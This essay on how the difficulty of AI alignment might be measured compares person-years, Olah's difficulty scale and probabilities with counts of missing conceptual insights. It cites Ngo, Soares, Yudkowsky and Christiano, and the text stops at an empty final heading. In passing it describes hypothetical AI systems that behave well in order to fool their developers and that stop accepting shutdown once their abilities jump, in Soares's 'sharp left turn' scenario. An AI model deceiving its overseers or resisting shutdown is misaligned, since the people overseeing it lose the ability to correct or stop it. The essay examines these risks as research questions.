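# Counting missing conceptual insights as a measure of alignment difficulty

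## How the difficulty of AI alignment is measured

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of human text, and developers then train it further by rewarding the responses they prefer. The resulting system usually does what they wanted in the cases they looked at, but it may not do so in others.

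Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by the company that makes the Claude models, uses chess to explain why alignment is difficult. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's. Developers who build a system more competent than human experts have the same trouble spotting its bad decisions.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) splits alignment into two problems. Hubinger uses "outer alignment" to mean overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and "inner alignment" to mean making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that its good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thought most models of late 2025 were "pretty well aligned". He attributed this partly to people still being able to review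 and correct a model's work, which he expected to stop working.

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it means for an agent to have goals and beliefs and to make decisions, and it is intended as a basis for alignment. An agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, a firm or a program. The older style of this work developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and drew on decision theory and logic. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* uses the name more broadly, for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. Many of the people who think alignment depends on a few missing ideas come from this field.

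### Why "hard" needs a unit

People who work on alignment disagree about how hard it is, and calling it "hard" is not precise enough to base a decision on. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, make the difficulty of alignment a central object of study. It also recommends that the project forecast whether it will solve alignment before smarter-than-human systems arrive, and be ready to halt development if the forecast is bad. The project can only make this forecast if it has an estimate of difficulty that can be compared with an estimate of when those systems will arrive.

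A research funder needs to know how much another year of work, or another hundred researchers, would improve the chances of success. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, groups the task of writing down a concrete description of human values with fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers. Nobody knows how hard these problems are even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a competent planner could estimate what it would cost. Cotton-Barratt argues that funders already act on some guess about difficulty when they choose between such problems, so they may as well examine that guess.

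Anthropic describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced systems. Anthropic adds that the pessimistic scenario might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about which scenario is true, and a useful measure of difficulty must be based on something else.

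### Effort and time

The most familiar unit is the person-year, one person working full time for a year, which is useful for budgeting. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the technical AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley (2026) compared the field's accumulated effort with that of three other undertakings.

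| Undertaking | Person-years | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP (unsolved) | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years so far |
| AI safety and alignment (unsolved) | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years so far |

Dearnaley had language models produce these Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that aim only at the right order of magnitude. One model put the effort on AI safety at 3,800 to 12,600 person-years and another at 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley could find no clear reason for the gap, so he kept the widest range. The table is precise enough to distinguish thousands of person-years from millions, but probably not to make much finer comparisons.

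Even so, it makes some claims easy to check. With 600 people working each year, a job the size of steam-engine safety would take 25 to 50 years if started from scratch, and one the size of Apollo would take nearly 6,000 years (own arithmetic). If the Apollo figure is right, finishing in a reasonable time would require a far larger field or machines that do most of the work.

Person-years are a poor measure of what kind of work a problem needs. Boiler inspectors account for most of the steam-engine total, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. Thermodynamics, a new branch of physics without which the job could hardly have been done well, accounts for 500 to 1,200, or about 4 per cent (own arithmetic). Someone who knew the total in 1820 would have learned almost nothing from it about the missing physics.

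Estimating difficulty in calendar years is more directly useful to the project head, because the estimate can be compared with the time left before very capable AI arrives. Dearnaley guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done, assumes there are perhaps 5 to 20 years left to finish it, and concludes that the field is probably moving too slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also reasons in years, but starts from the wide disagreement among experts about the difficulty, and argues that governments should therefore prepare for a long pause in case the work needs one.

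An estimate of difficulty in years holds only for a given workforce. Doubling the number of researchers might halve the estimate or barely change it, depending on how much of the work needs serial time, which is calendar time that adding people does not shorten. AI companies hope to change the workforce drastically by having AI systems do alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of this research is difficult to check and that errors in AI work may be harder to find than errors in human work. A large volume of automated research could therefore persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the AI systems doing it are not sabotaging anything. In that case, the person-years spent on alignment would rise quickly without bringing a real solution much closer.

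### Olah's scale

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a diagram that has since become the usual way to talk about the difficulty of alignment. Its horizontal axis marks five levels of difficulty: Trivial, Steam Engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and Impossible. P versus NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Olah drew curves for different camps to show how likely each camp considers each level. Anthropic's curve peaks between Steam Engine and Apollo and has a smaller peak near Impossible.

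The scale is useful because a person can spread their belief across several levels and still draw a practical conclusion. Dearnaley writes that clear evidence for Apollo would be an argument for spending on the scale of a moon programme, and that clear evidence for P versus NP or worse would be an argument for enforcing a pause. Hubinger also spreads his belief across levels. He thinks that if the only task is to train away misbehaviour that developers can easily detect, the difficulty is somewhere around Trivial or Steam Engine and the field can do it. He considers Apollo still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP.

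It is much less clear what the axis measures. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, takes the comparison literally. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes, which he allegedly drove into a wall. Such mistakes were tolerable because engineers could try again. With a superintelligent system there may be no second attempt, so on this view a problem only as hard as the steam engine could still end in disaster. Several readers objected that a fair reading of Olah's scale already includes that danger, and that a world with only one attempt belongs further to the right. One of them read the axis as total effort and suggested a number of person-hours as a crude replacement.

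Dearnaley's table shows why that replacement fails. He guesses that P versus NP will take between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years, which is about the range of steam-engine safety and roughly a hundredth of Apollo. By effort it belongs well to the left of Apollo, but Olah put it to the right. Dearnaley's explanation is that the axis measures the amount of work up to Apollo, and after that measures how far the problem depends on a shift in understanding that a government can't obtain by adding money and people. Few mathematicians can work on P versus NP, and hiring more would be difficult.

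Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, ranks possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to make AI safe in them, without using historical projects. Simple training on human feedback is enough in the easy worlds. Around level six, developers also need tools for looking inside a model to catch deception, and at level ten nothing works. This ranking is more useful to someone choosing what to research, since each level corresponds to something to build. But the order of the levels is open to dispute. John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, replied that human feedback rewards a model for fooling its raters, so plain prompting, which puts no such pressure on the model, would be safe in some worlds where training on feedback would not. The ranking also doesn't measure the distance between levels, so a funder cannot tell from it whether going from level six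 to level seven takes a year or a century.

### Probability of success

Many people instead state a probability, either that alignment will succeed or that AI will cause a catastrophe. Probabilities are useful for decisions about risk because people can compare them with the probabilities of other dangers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* points out that even the lower end of one researcher's range, a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, would exceed some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. Probabilities are also easy to revise in public. Hubinger first gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that the first stage of training, on text alone, would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, then lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent as larger models did not show the problem.

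A probability, though, mixes too many things together to be a good measure of difficulty. The steam-engine reply includes an offhand estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. That 10 per cent can hardly be about the difficulty of the research. A good part of it presumably reflects the worry, raised in the reply, that a company in a race would skip the work. Two people may both say 30 per cent even though one expects an easy problem and reckless companies and the other expects a very hard problem and careful companies.

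### The insight count

A conceptual insight is a new idea that changes how people understand a problem, as opposed to further work with known ideas. An insight count is the estimated number of such insights still needed to solve a problem. Dearnaley reports a similar count for building superintelligence, not aligning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks that building it will take between zero and two more developments as significant as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. His estimate includes both a range and a benchmark for the size of each development.

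The numbers are usually vaguer for alignment itself. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, Ngo reviews existing proposals and finds none powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He names functional decision theory as an example of the level of insight he is looking for, though he doesn't think it addresses alignment directly. In this account of rational choice, an agent reasons about the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

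People who count missing insights claim that the remaining work comes in separate pieces and that money does not reliably produce the next one. The other units do not include this claim. Dearnaley found the same view at the far end of Olah's scale, and counting insights adds a number to it. If three ideas are missing and extra staff would not bring them much sooner, the funder gets little for a larger budget, and the project head should try to gain time (own inference). The claim could be false. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) denies that one brilliant idea will solve AI safety and expects layers of imperfect defences and a great deal of infrastructure work, and Dearnaley leans the same way.

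Even if alignment does require three more conceptual insights, that number alone is no use to anyone with a deadline. To convert it into years or an amount of research, someone would first have to define what counts as one insight, list the missing ones, and find out how often insights of that kind occur.

The arrival rate of insights is the expected number per year. For example, a shop that sells about four pianos a year has an arrival rate of four buyers a year. The owner doesn't know when the next buyer will come, but if he has three pianos left, he can expect to sell them all in about nine months, though fifteen months wouldn't be very surprising. His estimate is only as accurate as the rate of four a year, which he based on past sales, assuming the coming year will be similar.

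Past cases used to estimate a new one are called a reference class. Cotton-Barratt gives proofreading as an example. Pages differ, but proofreaders have done enough of them to estimate fairly well how long one will take. They can estimate a whole book even better, because slow and quick pages average out. He doubts that research questions behave like this. A large question may divide neatly into ten smaller ones, with nearly all the difficulty in one of them, so quick answers to the other nine would barely help predict how long the last will take.

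The count of missing insights and the rate at which the field produces them must also use the same standard for what counts as an insight. If three insights on the scale of thermodynamics are missing and the field produces one every five years, a simple estimate is fifteen years. But if someone else calculated the rate by counting every influential paper, and got two a year, the estimate for the same three insights would be eighteen months (own illustration).

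## What counts as one insight

Anyone who counts missing insights needs a way to tell an insight from an ordinary good idea. Richard Ngo suggested one in 2022 as a rule of thumb for judging work on hard scientific problems. He argued that people who have made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the main idea so that listeners easily see it would be a big insight if true. The listeners don't have to believe the idea or agree that it solves the problem.

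Ngo's best examples are Einstein's claims that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. A physicist who thought either claim absurd could still have seen how much would change if it were right. Ngo puts Darwin in the same group, presumably because natural selection takes only a sentence or two to state and would obviously matter. He also includes Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who worked out how to measure information.

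For support, Ngo cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed solution to P versus NP is wrong. One sign is that the paper has no clear overview of how it gets past the barriers that stopped earlier attempts. Another is that the author can't immediately explain why the proof fails for similar-looking problems that computers can solve quickly. Ngo infers from this that a real solution would probably contain big ideas that its author could explain.

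Ngo also names some cases that don't fit. The clearest is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Someone who had just heard the construction could reasonably wonder whether it was profound or merely complicated, especially before Turing had used it to run a useful procedure or prove a theorem. In early quantum theory, physicists treated energy as coming in lumps because this made the equations work, and they considered it a hack. By his criterion, an observer at the time could have left both out of the count.

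Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that the criterion is too strict. He predicted that the history of almost any great solution, traced back far enough, includes a crucial step that didn't look like a big insight at the time. Often that step was partly wrong, and its author later discarded it. Shimi thought Ngo was judging Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories and Turing by his unfinished one. He also cited Galileo, who on one reading of the history made the idea of a moving Earth acceptable by changing what counted as rest and motion. Galileo's contemporaries would have seen this more as changing the rules than as an insight. Shimi worried that researchers who applied the criterion early would abandon the mistaken ideas that lead to good ones.

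Ngo welcomed the point about productive mistakes. He suggested that part of the trouble was that researchers don't say whether they mean that they may have an idea big enough to solve alignment, or that they understand little about the problem and this direction is the best they can think of. He would be pleased if his post did no more than get many of them to admit to the weaker claim. He denied using a double standard, saying that the big ideas came well before the mature theories, in Darwin's case by decades. Shimi answered that hindsight could still mislead, since an idea that looks clean inside a finished theory may have looked less compelling when it was new.

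Ngo's reply is a fair defence of the criterion as a check on people who claim a breakthrough, but it helps less with counting insights. If a clean idea grew out of five flawed ones, and nobody could have reached it without them, a historian could count one insight or six. The criterion also applies only to existing ideas, while a count of missing insights is about ideas that nobody has had yet (own inference).

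### If computing power were free

Counting missing ideas requires some way to tell that an idea is missing. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) tests for this by imagining that computing power is unlimited. He separates the open problems of AI that researchers know how to solve in principle, but not on any computer they could build, from those they couldn't solve even by brute force (trying every possibility). He argues that if you can't say how you would write the program for a computer the size of Jupiter, you are probably missing an important concept.

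His example is a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The program needs a model of the world in which it can find the carbon atoms and count their bonds. It must still find those atoms after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, even for an arbitrarily large computer.

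Soares contrasts this with a sealed, indestructible box that displays pictures and questions about them, and scores the answers. Brute force is enough to score well. A program can consider every possible explanation of the box up to some length, discard those that don't match the observations so far, and give the answers that the remaining ones predict will score well. It doesn't have to identify what any explanation is about. The box must be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and change the score.

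Chess shows how the test works and where it goes wrong. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly argued that it must have a person inside, but he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could play chess. His reason was that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move necessarily follows from another. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on method in alignment theory, points out that Poe had noticed what makes chess difficult for a computer, the huge number of possible continuations. But he had no idea how a machine could deal with them, and a bigger machine would not have helped him.

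Shannon (1950) supplied the missing idea in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A machine can play perfect chess by considering every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line ends eventually because the rules call a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards, picking the move with the best result for itself at its own turns and assuming the reply that is worst for it at the opponent's turns.

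It is also useless in practice. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves on each side gives 10<sup>120</sup>. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. His figures actually give about 10<sup>106</sup> years (own arithmetic), but the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

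On the unlimited-computation test, then, chess was missing a concept in 1836 but none after 1950. Yet IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. *Unbounded analysis* says that those 47 years required several new basic insights, including alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it level at worst, then sees that the opponent could answer a second move by winning the program's queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first.

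With 40 moves in every position, looking eight half-moves ahead means evaluating about 6.6 trillion positions. Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha-Beta* says pruning reduces this to about 5.1 million in the best case, when the program looks at the strongest moves first. Pruning doesn't change the answer, so nobody with unlimited computing power would need alpha-beta, and the test can't detect that it is missing.

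Much of the remaining work was labour. Shannon had already described how to score a position by counting pieces, with a queen worth 9 and a pawn 1, and how to stop searching only at quiet positions. He had also suggested ignoring unpromising moves and storing standard openings. He considered a microsecond per position "very optimistic" for the computers of his day. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, 200 times that speed (own arithmetic). Computer chess therefore advanced through both new ideas and faster machines, but the test counts everything after 1950 as labour.

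Unlimited computing power can also make an important question irrelevant. A good human chess player who sees a strong opponent give away a queen for no apparent reason suspects a trap. Any player who can't see the whole game has to decide how far to trust their own evaluation against that suspicion, but a player who can see every line to the end doesn't need to think about the opponent's intentions.

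*Unbounded analysis* warns about similar mistakes in alignment theory. One problem there is how an AI system could build a successor that keeps its goals. A theorist can appear to solve it by assuming that the system simulates the successor exactly, but this requires the system to be larger than the successor and removes the interesting difficulty. Another mistake is to represent the confusing part with a symbol that nobody knows how to calculate. In both cases the paper is suspiciously easy to write. A researcher who makes either mistake will think the missing concept has been found, so their count of missing insights will be one too low (own inference).

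The test can also make the count too high. Kaj Sotala, commenting on *MIRI's Approach*, suspected that part of the diamond problem comes from imagining a machine with a single true model of the world, which only unlimited computing power would allow. A real system would switch between rough and detailed models as needed. The question about the carbon atoms then becomes how to keep those models linked, which Sotala expected ordinary AI research to answer. If he was right, one of the missing concepts was partly a product of the test.

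Soares defended the test by imagining a programmer from the future who knows how to build a generally intelligent machine. The programmer would probably be able to explain how the machine forms its picture of the world. Soares asked one critic, Jacob Cannell, whether he instead expected the programmer to say that they don't know either, and just trained a big neural network for a long time. Today's language models are much closer to that second reply, because people built them without first learning to write down by hand how a system should represent the world. So even if the test shows that researchers lack a concept, they may not need it to build a working system (own inference). Whether they need it to build a safe one is a separate question.

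### The Textbook From The Future

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the visitor from the future is a textbook from a hundred years ahead, containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice. He thinks that with this book we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He uses the image to explain that he considers alignment possible in principle, and that the trouble is not having the book. It also suggests that we can test whether a problem is hard for lack of ideas by asking whether a short text of simple ideas would make it easy.

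His example is a small change in the design of neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any total to between 0 and 1. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero.

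The difference matters because training sends a correction backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of the activation function. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so after ten layers less than a millionth of the correction is left, if we ignore the strengths of the connections between units (own arithmetic). A ReLU has a slope of one for every positive total, so the correction can pass through at full strength. Anyone could have written down the ReLU formula in the 1960s, but Yudkowsky says the field took decades to discover, validate and popularise it.

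The textbook would include ideas that the unlimited-computation test misses, such as the ReLU and alpha-beta. With unlimited computing power, a researcher could try every possible setting of a sigmoid network and choose the best, so they would not need the ReLU.

But nobody can read the book, so the thought experiment relies on a guess about how long it would be and how simple its contents are. People who disagree about the difficulty of alignment will disagree about both. Yudkowsky also doesn't say how many ideas the book would contain, and a book that saves a century of work could contain three or three hundred.

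Readers of the textbook would also learn which ideas work, and this may be worth more than the ideas themselves. Yudkowsky believes that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries could solve alignment, and that most of the danger comes from having to get it right on the first critical try. If the right ideas were already in the literature, among hundreds of wrong ones, the number of ideas nobody has had would be zero. The textbook would still be enormously valuable, because the missing part would be the testing (own inference).

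Finally, a book of ideas doesn't provide the hardware needed to run them. If Shannon had received a 1997 textbook with every trick in Deep Blue, his computer would still have been far too slow to beat a world champion. When Yudkowsky gives a figure of six months, he assumes that the hardware and engineering skill already exist.

The three standards give different verdicts on the same ideas. In this table the verdicts are the reference's own judgement.

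| Idea | Recognisable at once as a big insight | Needed even with unlimited computing power | Belongs in the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Searching the whole game of chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alpha-beta pruning | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| ReLU | No | No | Yes |

Ngo's criterion counts between one and three of these four ideas as insights, the unlimited-computation test counts two, and the textbook counts all four. A report that four insights are missing is therefore ambiguous unless the person making it says which standard they used.

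### What a countable unit needs

Choosing one of these standards would help, but it would not make an insight a unit like a person-year. For that, two people who know the subject would have to draw the same boundaries between insights, the insights would have to be of comparable size, and the total could not depend on how finely someone describes the problem.

Even for famous results, it is unclear what counts as one insight. When a reader of Ngo's post asked what Kurt Gödel's insight had been, the reader got two answers. One was that simple arithmetic can imitate logical deduction, so a system of arithmetic can be used to reason about itself. The other was that Gödel had taken the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", and replaced "false" with "unprovable". His first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved,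 uses both ideas, so it could reasonably be counted as one insight or two.

It can be just as hard to say when an insight happened. *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* credits alpha-beta to John McCarthy at a conference in 1956, but notes that nobody formally specified it then. Chess Programming Wiki says several people invented it independently and lists approximations in 1958 and 1959 and descriptions in 1961 and 1963. Its inventors didn't make much of it. Chess Programming Wiki adds that human players already reason in roughly this way, though neither Turing nor Shannon noticed. Historians will date the same insight differently depending on whether they count the first idea or the first full description, and a careless one will count it several times.

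The size of an insight is also hard to agree on. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Soares gives the work of Judea Pearl and others on probabilistic graphical models as an example of the sort of tool that may still be missing. These models represent uncertain facts and their connections as a network, and Soares says they replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell replies that they quickly took over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised systems continued to dominate robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades. Both know the history and neither doubts that Pearl's idea was important, but they disagree about how much of the field it changed. A benchmark such as Yudkowsky's "as significant as the transformer" at least makes such disagreements visible.

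Computer chess also shows how much the level of description can change the total. Schaeffer lists six groups of improvements to the search:

- searching one move deep, then two, and so on (iterative deepening)
- storing the results of positions already searched
- changing the order in which the program looks at moves
- extending the search in some lines and cutting it short in others
- dropping lines that are probably bad
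- searching on many processors at once

With alpha-beta that makes seven, or eight if extending and cutting short are separate ideas.

A less generous historian could combine most of these insights. Storing results, ordering the moves and deepening step by step all help a program avoid needless work, and alpha-beta works best when good moves are searched early. All four could be parts of one idea, that a program should skip whatever can't change its decision. Shannon's paper already described searching some lines further than others, and the historian could class using many processors as engineering. The historian would then count only one new insight between 1950 and 1997, without disputing any facts.

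Counting eight insights in 47 years gives a rate of about one every six years, while counting only one gives a rate of one every 47 years. If someone else then says that alignment needs three more insights, those insights would take about 18 years at the first rate and 141 years at the second (own arithmetic).

Splitting insights into smaller ones does not change the expected wait if past and missing insights are split equally. Suppose three insights are missing and the field has produced one every ten years, so the expected wait is 30 years. Splitting every past and missing insight into four means that twelve are missing and the field has produced one every two and a half years, which still gives an expected wait of 30 years.

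Splitting each insight into four does change the uncertainty. If insights arrive independently at a steady average rate, like the piano buyers, the standard deviation (how far the actual wait typically falls from the average) is about 17 years for three insights and about 9 years for twelve (own arithmetic). The forecast looks almost twice as precise, though nobody has learned anything new. This extra precision isn't real, because the four parts of one idea probably don't arrive independently. Finding one often makes the others much easier to find.

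People are unlikely to divide past and future insights equally finely. They can list the steps in a past insight, but they don't yet know the steps in a missing one, so they write it as one item, such as "a theory of how an AI system keeps its goals". If that item turns into eight separate advances, as the single idea of efficient search did in chess, a forecast that uses a rate based on the detailed history will be too short (own inference).

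## Does alignment depend on a few breakthroughs?

Counting missing insights makes sense only if missing insights are what holds alignment up. People who believe this rarely set out the whole argument, but it needs four claims:

1. The methods that make today's models behave well will fail on systems far more capable than people.
2. The field lacks ideas, and more work with the ideas it already has will not make up for them.
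3. The missing ideas are few, and separate enough to count.
4. Adding people or money will not bring them much sooner.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, if alignment needs hundreds of small ideas, it may be very hard, but nobody could list what is missing. The whole argument is also less certain than any single claim in it. Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance (own arithmetic).

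### Whether today's methods will carry over

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train a system by letting it cause a catastrophe and then correcting it, so they have to do all the correcting while it is too weak to cause one. The good behaviour it learns must then survive when the system is much more capable and has new options. He expects many problems to appear only at that point, such as a system behaving well in order to fool its developers. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear after it. Developers may therefore first meet those problems in systems that are already deceiving them (own inference).

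Soares argues that abilities would survive this change better than good behaviour because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and a system that learns them can use them almost anywhere. But a system can think accurately in pursuit of any goal, and in training a wrong goal may produce the same behaviour as the right one. He compares this with evolution, which gave humans hunger and sexual desire because these led their ancestors to leave more descendants. When people became clever enough to understand this, they kept the desires and invented contraception rather than adopting the goal of leaving descendants.

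Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games. It teaches them to pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The system can now see that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, so it no longer accepts shutdown.

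Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubts that there will be such a leap. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism, Christiano (2022) argued that developers will keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so good behaviour never has to survive one drastic jump. He also prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely keep both traits across the present range of human ability. If the cleverest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, it might not fail until far beyond that range.

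This part of the disagreement is largely about how big the steps are between one system and the next. If the steps are small, each new system is a test of the methods that worked on the last one. Ngo, who shares many of Soares's worries, put his confidence in Soares's view at perhaps 20 per cent.

But today's methods could also fail without a sudden leap. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of the field's optimists, accepts in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that many of these methods will stop working as they do now once people can't understand what a model is doing. Developers currently read a model's outputs to write training examples, find faults and judge progress. With a much more capable model, he says, they would be trying to improve a score on a test they couldn't look at and didn't fully trust. Since Leike, Hubinger and Yudkowsky all expect this problem in some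 form, the first claim is probably the safest of the four.

### Whether the field lacks ideas or labour

In most of machine learning, researchers can make progress without understanding why their methods work, by trying many variations and keeping the ones that improve results. Ngo thinks this experience is a misleading guide to alignment because the problem is adversarial. He argues that the same training pressure that makes a system generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment by default, so a successful proposal must do something unusual to get the intelligence without the misalignment. Without a powerful insight to guide them, researchers are more likely to find a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see than one that works.

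Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have the same trouble. An inventor whose wheel stops turning can add weights and levers until nobody can say exactly why the new design should stop. It will still stop, because energy is conserved, and the extra parts only make the reason harder to find (own illustration).

Ngo therefore wants people who propose an alignment method to identify the step that solves the difficult part of the problem. His example is ARC's research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. Part of that problem is matching the model's concepts to human ones. Ngo spent a long time looking for the step that did this. When he asked Christiano, Christiano mainly answered that the matching might turn out to be easy, which Ngo strongly doubted.

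Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, replied that Ngo was asking the wrong question. Drexler considers alignment an engineering task because its purpose is to make something, not to understand something that already exists, as in science. Spaceflight was hard, and he says engineers achieved it without a special insight. It would not have been useful to ask which part of a moon rocket solved the hard problem. Engineers also got from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics by improving many components and combining them.

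His own picture of advanced AI has the same structure. In his "comprehensive AI services" model, general intelligence comes from many systems that each perform a service, including developing new services. He expects some alignment problems to be easier in that setting and others harder, and he didn't offer the model as a solution to alignment. Ngo replied that a single general system can do much more than the model implies.

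Drexler's examples show that a very hard project need not wait for a central idea, but both started from a good deal of theory. Rocket engineers had Newton's mechanics and could calculate roughly how much fuel they needed to reach orbit before they built anything. The electronics industry had to invent the transistor along the way, which plausibly counts as an insight. Rocket failures are also usually obvious (own inference). If Ngo is right to worry that alignment has no equivalent of Newton's mechanics and that its failures may be hard to see, the field is closer to spaceflight before Newton than to spaceflight in 1950.

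Soares does not fully agree with either of them. He considers alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, as people have done many times before. People often think he considers it extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, which he calls flatly false. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. Funders could help change what researchers work on even if nobody has had a new idea.

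### Whether the missing ideas are few

An insight count relies most on the assumption that there are only a few separate ideas to find, but people argue for this assumption the least. Ngo's examples from Einstein and Darwin show that some great solutions centred on a compact idea, but not how many such ideas alignment needs. Yudkowsky's Textbook From The Future doesn't specify a number either.

The best argument that only a few insights are missing comes from Wentworth. In a discussion of Soares's views, he said that researchers who examine different approaches to alignment quickly and repeatedly run into similar bottlenecks. He tries to work on problems that block many strategies at once. If twenty plans all fail in the same two places, two ideas might fix most of them (my example, not Wentworth's).

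Christiano accepted this way of reasoning but wasn't convinced that Soares had found such a bottleneck. He would have agreed if people had looked at a range of plausible approaches, convinced themselves that each would fail, and then introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common. He thought this hadn't happened yet.

Some evidence also suggests that the number of missing insights isn't small. Christiano says that ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones that Yudkowsky lists. About half of ARC's ten overlap with Yudkowsky's, so the two lists together contain about 25 difficulties.

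Ecologists can estimate a fish population by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Half of ARC's difficulties were already on Yudkowsky's list, so by the same reasoning his twenty would be about half of all the difficulties, which gives a very rough total of 40 (own arithmetic). The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but Yudkowsky and the ARC authors had discussed the subject with each other for years, which probably increased the overlap and made the total too low. More importantly, the number of missing insights could differ from the number of difficulties, because one idea might remove ten difficulties or one difficulty might need several ideas.

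The number of missing insights also depends on which route the field takes. Yudkowsky distinguishes between building a system that wants what people would want after careful reflection and building one that accepts correction even though it doesn't share all their values. He thinks both are unworkable at present, for different reasons, but a project would need only one to work. Christiano makes a similar point about hopes for alignment in general, where any of several things could be enough. If one route lacks four ideas and another lacks two, a full list would have up to six entries, although the second route's two would be enough (own illustration).

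Yudkowsky also says that intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why the same kind of thinking can solve very different problems, and that alignment has no comparable core. He says this mainly to explain why training produces intelligence more easily than good goals, so it doesn't contradict his textbook of simple ideas. But anyone who accepts the claim has less reason to expect one compact theory of alignment (own inference).

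### Whether more people would help

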